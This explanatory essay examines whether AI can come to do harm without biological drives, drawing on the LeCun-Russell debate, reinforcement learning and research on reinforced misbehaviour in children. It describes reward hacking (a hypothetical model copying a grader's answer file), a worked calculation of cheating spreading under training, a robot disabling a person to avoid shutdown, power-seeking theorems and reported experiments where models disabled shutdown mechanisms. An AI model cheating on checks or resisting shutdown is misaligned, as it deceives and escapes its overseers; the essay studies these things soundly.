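# Can harmful AI behavior arise without biological drives? What research on human misconduct shows

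## What does it mean to say that AI has no motive to do harm?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning a series of steps. The best-known are language models, which produce text. Developers also connect these models to tools that let them send e-mail, run code or spend money, and call the result an agent. People worried that clever machines might turn on their makers long before these systems existed. Some scientists and philosophers reply that this worry is confused. They argue that people lie, steal and kill because evolution gave them hunger, fear, lust and a desire for status, and that a machine has none of these, so nothing would move it to do harm.

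A biological drive is an inherited bodily or emotional need, such as hunger, fear or sexual desire, that moves an animal to act. Misconduct is behavior that harms others or breaks a rule that someone has given the actor, whether or not it is a crime. Psychologists trace a good deal of human misconduct to learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them and copy what they see others get away with. AI systems learn too, so the claim that they have no motive to do harm should be tested rather than simply accepted.

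### The argument and its defenders

The best-known argument that AI has no motive to do harm is *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They wrote that people conflate intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primates, whose intelligence helped them rise in their groups and reproduce. In their view, intelligence does not create a wish to dominate any more than horns or claws do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are intelligent but live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, and dominance seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. Zador and LeCun argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve this way, so in them "intelligence and survival are decoupled"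 and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun later defended this view against the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The psychologist Steven Pinker draws the same distinction more generally in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In humans, reasoning happens to come with goals such as beating rivals and accumulating resources, because a competitive process produced both. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to assume that such goals are part of intelligence itself.

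Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then turned to brain research, attributed drives to the older parts of the brain. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) distinguishes these parts, which handle breathing, sex and emotion, from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a podcast interview about the book, he told Guy Kawasaki that the neocortex builds a model of the world and has no drives of its own. He compared it to a map, which a general can use for war and a merchant for trade. In his view, an intelligent machine would be like the map, with no drives of its own. Hawkins said someone could build a machine with its own motivations by also recreating the older parts of the brain, but he thought this would be very hard and added that "no one's doing that."

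This argument depends on the claim that AI did not evolve, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has denied. AI systems vary, each generation descends from the last, and the market keeps the successful ones, which meets the textbook conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favor selfish, deceptive systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection comes in degrees, and that the more an intelligent chooser directs it, the less it resembles selection in the wild. Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, gave the example of dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, so they also meet the textbook conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders decide which dogs have puppies and exclude those that bite. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and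 release, and they rush to retrain a chatbot that insults or endangers its users.

However, if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without supervision, Boudry would expect hardy, selfish ones to win. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In another article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he notes that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Current systems fit the breeder scenario.

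Assembled from these pieces, the no-drives argument runs as follows:

1. The harm that people do on purpose springs from drives that natural selection gave them.
2. Natural selection did not shape AI systems; people design, train and select them.
3. So AI systems have no biological drives.
4. So AI systems have no motives of their own for doing harm.

The first premise is a claim about people, which evidence on appetites and genes can support or weaken. Boudry's work makes the second premise defensible, at least for as long as companies control which systems get built. "No biological drives" then follows without much trouble. The weak step is from "no biological drives" to "no motives", because it assumes that only a biological drive can act as a motive, and none of the argument's four lines says so. Even if every human crime did come from some appetite, that would be a fact about how people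 come to do harm, just as flapping is a fact about how birds fly. It would leave open whether something built differently could come to do harm in another way.

### Which harm is in dispute

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI can do harm. Zador and LeCun expect armies to weaponize it, and they list failures in life-critical applications among the real risks. Pinker closes with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the danger lies in what people make of the machine.

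Those risks come in two familiar kinds. An AI system can cause harm by accident, as when a program misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated, or because a person directs it to, as when a fraudster has a model write convincing fake letters from a bank. Both kinds can be explained without reference to the system's motives, so the argument that AI has no drives does not address them.

The claim that AI has no motive to do harm does rule out harm that a system arrives at by itself, where no one asked for the harmful or rule-breaking act and the act is not an accident but the means by which the system gets its result. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has had an accident, but if it deletes the record of a failed test and its work is accepted as a result, it seems fair to ask what moved it to do so. The distinction is not always sharp. Still, an investigator can usually find out whether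 the act helped bring about the result without first deciding whether machines have feelings.

### How developers make a language model

Whether an AI system could have a motive to do harm depends on how it came to behave as it does. Developers shape a language model's behavior through a training procedure, usually in three stages. They don't specify what the model will do in each situation, so the word "programmed" is misleading.

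In the first stage, the model learns to predict human text. The training software shows it a passage from an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the right prediction more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text as a person might have written it, including recipes, proofs, threats and excuses.

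The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. This turns a model that imitates text in general into one that behaves like an assistant.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own outputs, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The score is called the reward, but the system need not feel or want it. The training software uses it to raise the probability of outputs that scored high and lower the probability of the rest. This changes the policy, which is the rule, stored in the trained system, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

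In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model to write a short program that names the day of the week for any date. The grader tests the program on three dates and gives a point for each correct answer. The file containing those dates and their answers is in a folder the model can open. On most attempts, the model writes a program that calculates the day but mishandles leap years, and it earns two points. On one attempt in fifty, it opens the file, copies the dates and answers into its program, and earns three. The training software makes the higher-scoring kind of attempt a little more likely each time. After many rounds, the model copies the answers on nearly every attempt, and the resulting programs don't work for other dates.

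Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. If the developer had told the model to leave that file alone, the copying would also be misconduct. The developer never wanted the copying, and it can be explained without supposing that the model has hunger, fear or ambition.

The example also shows that domestication, as in dog breeding, keeps people in charge of selection but does not guarantee that they select what they intended. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected in a reply to Boudry that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior because they no longer understand the insides. Boudry grants this in *What Does AI Want?* and answers, correctly, that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. But selecting on visible traits favors whatever passes inspection, and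 in the example the copied answers pass it better than the honest work.

Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, recommends that developers give AI systems only conditional goals, which apply while the system runs and are always open to new instructions. Developers could perhaps add a clause that sets the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. This advice is sensible, but it has a similar gap. With a language model, a grader has to apply the clause, so the clause penalizes only the resistance that the grader detects.

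### Three things "motive" can mean

In everyday speech a motive is often a felt urge, such as the hunger behind a theft or the rage behind a blow. The no-drives argument is strongest when "motive" is used in this sense. None of the three training stages gives a model hormones or a body that needs food. When a model writes that it dreads being switched off, its training to predict human text explains the sentence well enough. Boudry compares such passages to love letters from a chatbot, which nobody should take for love. Whether language models feel anything is unsettled, but his side does not have to settle it, because anyone who claims that a model is afraid must provide evidence beyond the model's words.

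A motive can also be a goal that guides planning, meaning a state of affairs that a system represents and chooses steps to reach. Detectives use the word this way when they say that an heir had a motive, whatever the heir felt. Biology matters much less here, because Pinker's own account implies that machines without drives can have such goals. Early in his chapter, he explains purpose as control that reduces the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state, and he credits Wiener with showing that machines can have it. He holds that a machine's purposes would not include conquest, but he needs a separate argument against the fear that a machine might pursue a harmless goal by ruinous means. He argues that people would test such a machine before trusting it, and that a truly intelligent system would understand what they meant. Both points may be right, but neither depends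 on evolution.

Boudry is more guarded about goals, a word he thinks covers two different things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that they carry from one situation to the next and will not bargain away, while a program has a narrow target that ends with the task. A chess engine plays to win but doesn't resist being unplugged one move before mate. The contrast works for chess engines but fits less well with agents that work on a single assignment for hours, and Boudry accepts that someone could build a system with lasting goals. He denies only that such goals arise automatically once a system is intelligent enough. Russell's quip that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead is an argument against that denial.

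In the last and simplest sense, a motive is a learned tendency to repeat what worked before. Psychologists call the process behind it reinforcement, in which the consequence of a behavior makes that behavior more frequent. Reinforcement is positive if the actor gains something and negative if something unpleasant stops. If a clerk pads an expense claim, gets the money and pads the next one as a result, the padding has been positively reinforced, though the clerk may never have planned to defraud anyone.

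Training can reinforce behavior in a language model even if the model has no inborn needs. A defender of the no-drives argument could reasonably reply that money works on the clerk because it buys things, some of which, like food, satisfy needs the clerk was born with. Psychologists call food a primary reinforcer, because it works without learning, and money a secondary reinforcer, because it gains its power through learning. Without any inborn needs, the defender could argue, no consequence would reinforce anything. That is plausible for animals. In a language model, however, the training software reads the score and changes the policy directly, whether or not anything inside the model needs the score. Boudry objects that a deployed model has no stake in whether its deceptions succeed, since its survival does not depend on them. That seems true, and it is a reason not to call the behavior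 selfish, but a tendency that training has written into the policy does not need a stake to keep operating.

A reader on Human Progress confronted Boudry with experiments by Palisade Research in which several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Boudry replied that the same models complied under other wordings, so the behavior was "brittle, local policy-following" and not a drive to stay alive. His account is hard to fault as a description of what training produces, but it still leaves the models with a tendency to act against an operator's wishes in certain settings. Later in the discussion, he agreed that bad outcomes do not require human-style motives, and he warned against giving today's agents access to one's computer and bank account.

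He still defends a narrower claim than line 4 of the argument. He says that taking over the world against determined human resistance would require long-term planning and dispositions that stay stable across contexts, and he sees neither in current models. Evidence against this claim would have to show that learned tendencies last, spread to tasks where no one trained them, or start to steer a system's plans, and a copied answer sheet in a date program doesn't show any of these.

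## Can a system have reason to do harm without a biological drive?

The no-drives argument resembles a theory of motivation that many psychologists held in the 1940s and 1950s, which said that a reward works only because it relieves a need. On that view, a creature with no needs could not learn from reward. Most psychologists later abandoned the theory, and AI developers now use a mathematics of reward that does not include needs. A system could also arrive at harm through planning, by choosing a harmful act because it helps with a goal that is harmless in itself.

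### Reward as relief from a need

According to a history of motivation theories by Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into psychology from engineering, where it means the supply of energy that sets a machine such as an automobile moving.

Clark Hull turned the idea into a theory of learning. A lack of food or water produces an unpleasant state of arousal, the drive, which makes the animal active. If some act reduces the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that act in similar circumstances. Hull expressed the result as a product, which appears in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022):

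strength of response = habit × drive

Hull's formula multiplies habit strength by drive, so a rat with a strong habit of pressing a lever won't press it if its drive is zero. Likewise, a machine with no drives would do nothing, whatever it had learned. If Hull was right, it seems much safer to infer that a system with no biological drives has no motives.

But animals also work for things that relieve no need. Rats run mazes and press bars for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no calories. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys kept playing with mechanical puzzles when nobody rewarded them. When he introduced rewards, they explored the puzzles less of their own accord. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017) recount in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* that some researchers tried to save the theory by adding a drive to explore. But animals often seek out novelty,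 which should increase such a drive rather than relieve it, and a theory that adds a new drive for each new behavior explains little.

The most damaging evidence came from experiments in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, which James Olds and Peter Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). In the method described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat stood in a small box with a pedal, and each press sent a brief current through wires in its brain. Without current, rats pressed about five times an hour or less once they had got used to the box. With current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and they reached 7,000 when the wires were in one region. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified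 grid to reach the pedal, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

In Hull's theory, a drive consists of strong stimulation of this kind, so the stimulation should have worked as a punishment. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes a finding from the 1960s that is further evidence against the theory. The electrodes that rats worked to switch on often made them start eating, drinking or mating. If reward means the reduction of hunger, an electrode that increases hunger should be unpleasant, yet the rats kept switching it on.

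Relieving a need directly was also a poor reward. In experiments that Berridge reviews, hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to go straight into the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Food delivered to the stomach can, however, be a strong reward under some conditions. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes a 1988 experiment by Sclafani and Nissenbaum in which rats came to prefer a flavor that accompanied infusions of carbohydrate into the stomach, choosing it 96% of the time. But those rats had unlimited food throughout, so hunger cannot explain what they learned.

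Drive reduction still has some supporters. One group of researchers found that mice avoid a flavor they tasted while their hunger neurons were being stimulated, which suggests that hunger itself is unpleasant. But others found that mice will work to turn those neurons on.

These findings refute the claim that reward always relieves a need, but they don't show that reward can work without biology. Rats inherited their taste for sweetness and the brain circuits that Olds stimulated, and monkeys presumably inherited their curiosity. A defender of the no-drives argument could therefore give up Hull's theory and say that learning requires an inherited reward system, even if it doesn't require a need. Testing that version requires asking what something must do to count as a reward.

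### Reward without a need

In his 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect alone: "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces." Skinner thought the only way to tell whether an event reinforces a behavior was to measure how often the behavior occurs, make the event follow it, and see whether the frequency changes. He warned against guessing from what we ourselves find rewarding.

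Skinner saw nothing circular in defining a reinforcer as whatever strengthens behavior, because this only sorts events by their measured effects. He agreed that it would be circular to then say that food strengthens behavior because it is a reinforcer. The definition leaves open why an event has its effect. For animals the reason may well involve evolution, while for a language model it is the rule that the training software follows.

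Two formulas make the difference clear. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's idea in modern form. They describe the body at time t by a list of quantities, Hₜ, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each has a setpoint, the level that is best for the animal. The drive, D(Hₜ), measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

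r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose that only temperature matters, that the setpoint is 37°C, and that the drive is the distance from it. If a lamp warms a chilled animal from 35°C to 36°C, the drive falls from 2 to 1, so the reward is 1. If the same lamp warms a comfortable animal from 37°C to 38°C, the reward is −1. The lamp's value depends entirely on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behavior that collects the most reward also best keeps the body near its setpoints.

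Keramati and Gutkin's version avoids several of Hull's problems because it joins the drive to a learning process. Reward can pass to whatever predicts it, which explains how secondary reinforcers such as money become rewarding. Animals can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days they learned to compensate, and when the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as a mistake, because the animal judges from the sweet taste that the food will meet a need.

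To account for overeating, however, they add an extra term, T, to the reward for very tasty food. T doesn't depend on the state of the body, and in their simulations it keeps the animal eating after it has had enough. So even a theory based on bodily needs can include rewards that don't serve them.

The reinforcement learning that shapes language models needs no bodily term at all. In its simplest form, which researchers call the policy-gradient rule, the training software changes the model after each attempt like this:

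new θ = old θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model, and π(a | s) is the probability that it produces output a in situation s. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The step size, α, scales the change, and r is the reward. A positive r makes the output more likely, a negative r makes it less likely, and the further r is from zero, the larger the effect. The rule works the same way whether a researcher calculates r from a simulated thirst or a company calculates it from the number of tests a program passes, because r may be any number.

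Part of this mathematics also describes animals. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected and uses the difference, called the reward prediction error, to adjust the value it gives to the act. Brain cells that release dopamine appear to signal this error, and they fire in a burst when food arrives unexpectedly. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity to train artificial systems, which is a good reason to take the comparison with animals seriously.

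The comparison is limited because the state of an animal's body affects what it learns. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, raises dopamine activity, while leptin and insulin lower it. A language model has nothing like this unless someone builds it in. Dopamine also seems to have less to do with pleasure than scientists once thought. When Berridge and his colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains, the rats still made the facial movements that go with enjoying a sweet taste, but no longer tried to get food. In Berridge's terms, they had lost "wanting" but kept "liking". If this is right, even in rats the process that motivates the animal is separate from the pleasure it feels.

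### How cheating could become a habit

The policy-gradient rule can teach a system to cheat when cheating earns a higher average reward than honest work. Suppose honest work on a task earns 0.6 on average, because it sometimes fails. Cheating earns 1 if the grader misses it and −1 if the grader catches it, which happens 10% of the time. The average reward for cheating is therefore 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

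The system holds two numbers, c for cheating and h for honest work, and a formula called softmax turns them into a probability of cheating:

p = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eʰ)

At the start, p is 5%. After an attempt, the rule changes the number for the chosen action by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and moves the other number by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a step size of 1, the average change in c is

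p × (1 − p) × 0.8 − (1 − p) × p × 0.6 = 0.2 × p × (1 − p)

and h falls by the same amount. In the first step p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so c rises by only 0.0095 and the probability of cheating goes from 5% to about 5.1%. Growth is slow at first because the system seldom cheats and so seldom collects the higher reward. If every step makes the average change, the probability of cheating reaches 10% after about 29 steps, 25% after about 51 and 50% after about 63. It passes 90% near step 96.

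A single run would be more erratic. When the probability of cheating is 5%, one cheat that the grader misses would raise it to about 26%, and one that the grader catches would lower it to less than 1%. If the grader happens to catch the early cheats, a system might settle on honest work even though cheating earns more reward on average. Developers reduce this noise by averaging over many attempts and taking smaller steps.

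The outcome depends heavily on the grader. If it detects a fraction d of the cheats, cheating earns an average reward of 1 − 2d, which equals the 0.6 for honest work when d is 20%. Above 20%, cheating earns less than honest work, so training makes it rarer. Below 20%, cheating still spreads, but better detection slows it. At 15% detection, cheating takes about 125 steps to reach one attempt in two, compared with 63 at 10%. A heavier penalty can also reduce the reward for cheating. With detection at 10%, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 lowers the average reward for cheating to exactly 0.6. However, a heavier penalty has no effect on a cheat that the grader never detects.

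Training also can't reinforce a cheat that the system never tries. If p is zero, the average change is zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can give a very small probability. If the system starts by cheating once in a million attempts, cheating would take about 2.5 million steps to reach 50% if each step made the average change. In a real run of ten thousand attempts, the cheat would probably never occur. A system might therefore stay honest for a long time only because it hadn't found the cheat. A more capable system that tries a greater variety of things would be more likely to find it.

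The example assumes that the grader rewards cheating, so it can't show how often real graders make that mistake, although trained models do cheat in practice. It does show that learned misconduct requires only three things: the cheat occurs at least occasionally, the grader scores it above honest work on average, and a learning rule acts on the score. In animals, an inherited reward system supplies that rule, but in a language model, programmers supply it. The no-drives argument therefore still fails if its defenders claim that misconduct requires an inherited reward system rather than needs.

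A habit of this kind is a motive only in the sense of a learned tendency. A system could acquire it without representing a goal, whereas harm that serves a goal requires planning.

### Harm as a step toward a harmless goal

An instrumental subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Money and staying alive, for example, are useful to people with very different ambitions. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that the same holds for machines. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" rather than biological drives. They follow from having a goal, even if nobody builds in a survival instinct.

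Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and others are easy to think of. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an AI would have no reason to gather more, but few customers would pay for it.

The best-known illustration is Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Russell and Yann LeCun argued about it in a public Facebook discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described the case as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person.

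Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. Leaving the person alone earns 0.99 on average, and pressing the button earns 1, so the best policy is to press it. Pressing it is still best if the chance is one in a million. Russell stressed that the model contains no hatred, no wish for power and no survival instinct.

This is mathematically correct, and it refutes the claim that a motive for harm must come from a biological drive. But the case is very artificial, because pressing the button carries no penalty, nobody retaliates, and the designer has placed no value on the person. LeCun's replies concern what happens when a designer changes those features.

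### Can designers remove the reason?

LeCun first answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so it can be turned off then. He is right about that, as Boudry is about the chess engine, but the harm in Russell's example happens before the delivery, while the robot still has the reason. Some tasks also have no natural end. Another participant in the discussion suggested an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Such a system would never reach a point where being switched off no longer affected its goal.

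LeCun's more important reply was that designers would not be foolish enough to leave out safeguards. They could add terms to the objective that penalize harm, and add more when unexpected problems appeared. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. A safeguard of this kind works in the coffee example. If the penalty for disabling the person is 0.05 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the expected reward is 0.95 for disabling the person and 0.99 for leaving them alone, so the best policy is to leave them alone.

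The penalty, however, covers only the act that the designer thought of. Anthony Zador, LeCun's co-author, inadvertently gave an example. He objected that killing people would be a risky way for a robot to protect itself, since people fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have many alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for hurting people would not stop a robot from shielding its switch. The designer could add a penalty for blocking the switch, but would then have to think of a robot that hides, or one that persuades its owner to leave it running. Richard Mallah, who also took part, argued that there are too many such conditions to write down, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release systems before they have finished trying.

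The two sides also disagreed about a real case. LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. In his view, people normally deal with a bad objective this way, by noticing its side effects and correcting it. Russell saw the case as evidence for his own view, since a company full of capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users. The case supports both views, because it shows that intelligent designers make this mistake and can sometimes fix it afterward.

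LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people. Society can influence people's goals only indirectly, through upbringing and law, and the threat of punishment gives them subgoals such as "don't steal". He argued that engineers can change a machine's objective directly. That would be an advantage in a system that contains an explicit objective and uses it to choose actions, but a language model doesn't work that way. If its developers change the reward and retrain it, they get a new policy, which they still have to judge by its behavior.

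LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because people trained systems in advance to optimize an objective and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. The claim about autonomy is now out of date, since agents work through long assignments with tools. The claim about objectives still partly holds, because a trained model need not be pursuing the score it was trained on. But if a system operates without regard to its objective, the safeguards in that objective can protect people only through what the system learned from them in training.

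LeCun also noted that even a very intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and he proposed building specialized AI systems to stop dangerous ones, much as police stop criminals. In the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's summary of the debate, Russell worried that these defensive systems would have weapons and could go wrong in the same way. LeCun further argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in ones, because solitary animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate others even though power might be useful to them. He is right to caution against assuming that a system acts on every reason we can find for it, but the behavior of an orangutan that doesn't plan far ahead is weak evidence about a machine that does.

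By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives and that people must be able to update those incentives. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio was less sure, and pointed out that more capable agents find it easier to exploit a flaw in their objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react.

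### Do most goals give a reason to seek power?

Zador also suggested that disabling a person, even if it is the best solution in one model, might be a strange and rare solution in general, like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. Russell's example can't settle this because it covers only one model. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to determine how common it is for solutions to involve staying alive and keeping options open, but they did not address attacks on people.

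In an example based on the video game Pac-Man, the character can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign the values. Death has the highest value in two of them, and in the other four the best choice is to stay alive. Staying alive is the best choice more often because it leads to two of the three outcomes, even if the agent doesn't value survival itself.

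Turner and Tadepalli then showed that this holds even if the agent does not choose the best option, as long as its decisions are "retargetable". Roughly, this means that whenever some setting of the decision procedure leads to death, swapping the values of outcomes gives another setting that leads to survival. If each setting that leads to death has n different counterparts of this kind, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In Pac-Man, n is 2. The result does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, because such a procedure is not retargetable.

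The mathematics can also apply to learning systems. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a player who leaves the first room can end on far more screens than one who stays. An agent that could reach any of these final screens would leave under most ways of assigning reward to them. An older learning program called DQN never gets out of the room, so changing its rewards can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better learning methods are more retargetable, because people value methods that can learn many different tasks. If so, the tendency to keep options open would grow as the methods improve.

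In this research, an agent "seeks power" if it moves to situations from which it could do well under a wide range of reward functions. Leaving a room counts, as does avoiding a ghost, and neither harms anyone. The result points to harm only if we also assume that a person is restricting the system's options and that the system can find a way around that person. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world. The results don't apply if the system's decisions are not retargetable, and they give no cause for concern if its aims match human interests.

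The word "most" also raises a philosophical problem. The theorem counts rearrangements of values, giving an agent that loves being eaten by ghosts the same weight as one that loves cherries. This count can be read as a probability only if we assume that each rearrangement is equally likely, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Training also doesn't guarantee that a system's goals match its reward function, as Turner and Tadepalli note. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied rational agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased toward keeping their options open and preserving their desires, but he did not find a general bias toward acquiring resources. He judged that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

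This objection weakens the theorem as a forecast but does little to help the no-drives argument. Developers choose goals for their usefulness, and a system usually has to be running to do anything useful, so the goals they choose may give it reason to stay in operation even more often than random goals would. Developers can also choose safeguards that counter this tendency. Whether the goals or the safeguards have more influence depends on what a particular system learned in training, which can't be determined by counting possible goals.

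## Can attention or relief from demands keep harmful behavior going in people?

A learning rule can make cheating a habit in a machine if cheating scores well. Psychologists test whether people acquire harmful habits in a similar way by changing what happens after a harmful act and seeing whether the act becomes more or less frequent. Most of this research concerns children with developmental disabilities who injure themselves or attack others. For many of them, an adult's attention or a break from a difficult task keeps the behavior going.

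### How a functional analysis works

Skinner had said the only way to learn whether an event reinforces a behavior is to test it. The psychologist Ivar Lovaas and his colleagues ran such a test in 1965 with a nine-year-old girl who injured herself. According to the review *Functional analysis* (2023), she hurt herself more often when adults responded with sympathetic comments and less often when they stopped responding.

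In 1976, Edward Carr and his colleagues found a different pattern in a young disabled boy, who hurt himself mostly when adults asked him to do things. If an adult said "Okay, let's go", which had usually meant that the requests were over, he hurt himself less. If the adult said "The sky is blue", he kept hurting himself at a high rate. The boy behaved as if hurting himself was a way to get out of the requests.

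Each of these experiments tested one explanation. In 1982 Brian Iwata and four colleagues published a procedure that compares several explanations in the same person. Researchers now call it a functional analysis, and it varies the consequences of one person's problem behavior to find which of them keeps it going. Nine children and adolescents with developmental disabilities took part, all of whom injured themselves, for example by banging their heads or biting themselves. Each went through four conditions in 15-minute sessions that alternated over several days:

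- In the attention condition, an adult tells the child to play with some toys and then turns to other work. When the child hurts herself, the adult comments on it at once and touches her briefly. The adult ignores everything else she does.
- In the demand condition, the adult gives the child difficult schoolwork and prompts her if she doesn't start. When she hurts herself, the adult stops the task and turns away for 30 seconds.
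- In the alone condition, the child is in an empty room with no toys and nobody to respond.
- In the play condition, which serves as the comparison, the child has toys and no work. The adult stays close and gives her praise and touch every 30 seconds unless she is hurting herself, which the adult ignores.

If the child hurts herself often in the attention condition and rarely during play, attention is probably keeping the behavior going. A high rate in the demand condition suggests that escape from the task is keeping it going. If the rate is high when she is alone, other people's reactions can't be the reason, and the behavior probably produces its own reinforcement, such as a sensation she likes or relief from pain. High rates in two of the test conditions suggest two causes. A high rate in every condition, including play, is harder to interpret because it may reflect sensory effects that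 are always available or a cause that nobody tested.

For most of the nine participants, self-injury was consistently more frequent in one condition than in the others, but that condition differed from person to person. The form and severity of the injury did not show which condition it would be. Two children who bang their heads equally hard may therefore do so for different reasons, and an observer can't identify those reasons just by watching. This is a reason not to assume, as people readily do, that rage or despair lies behind a violent act.

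The procedure deliberately provokes the behavior it studies. Iwata (2016), in *Functional Analysis of Problem Behavior*, compares it to a dermatologist's patch test for allergies and points out that being ignored or asked to work is an everyday experience.

### What keeps the behavior going

Iwata and colleagues later combined 152 analyses of self-injury, conducted over 11 years and about 4,000 sessions, in *The functions of self-injurious behavior* (1994). Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations kept the behavior going in 58 cases (38.1%). Attention, or access to food or objects, did so in 40 cases (26.3%), and the behavior's own sensory effects in 39 (25.7%). Eight cases (5.3%) had more than one cause, and the remaining seven (4.6%) showed no pattern they could interpret.

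Other people's reactions alone explained nearly two-thirds of the cases. But in a quarter of all cases, the behavior had no social function and would presumably have continued whatever anyone else did.

Self-injury mainly harms the person who does it, so aggression is a closer match for misconduct. Matson, Sipes and colleagues reviewed 173 studies in *Behaviors and corresponding functions addressed via functional assessment* and found that the most common functions of both self-injury and aggression were to get attention and to escape demands. Iwata's chart of probable functions lists social consequences for aggression, tantrums and disobedience, but no sensory ones. That makes sense, because hitting someone usually produces a reaction.

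Even unkind attention can keep harmful behavior going. In an experiment by Piazza and colleagues (1999), scolding reinforced problem behavior more strongly than praise for both participants. Broussard and Northup (1997) found that disruptive classroom behavior depended more on attention from classmates than on attention from adults. An adult who scolds a child may therefore be reinforcing the behavior, and ignoring it may not work if other children are laughing.

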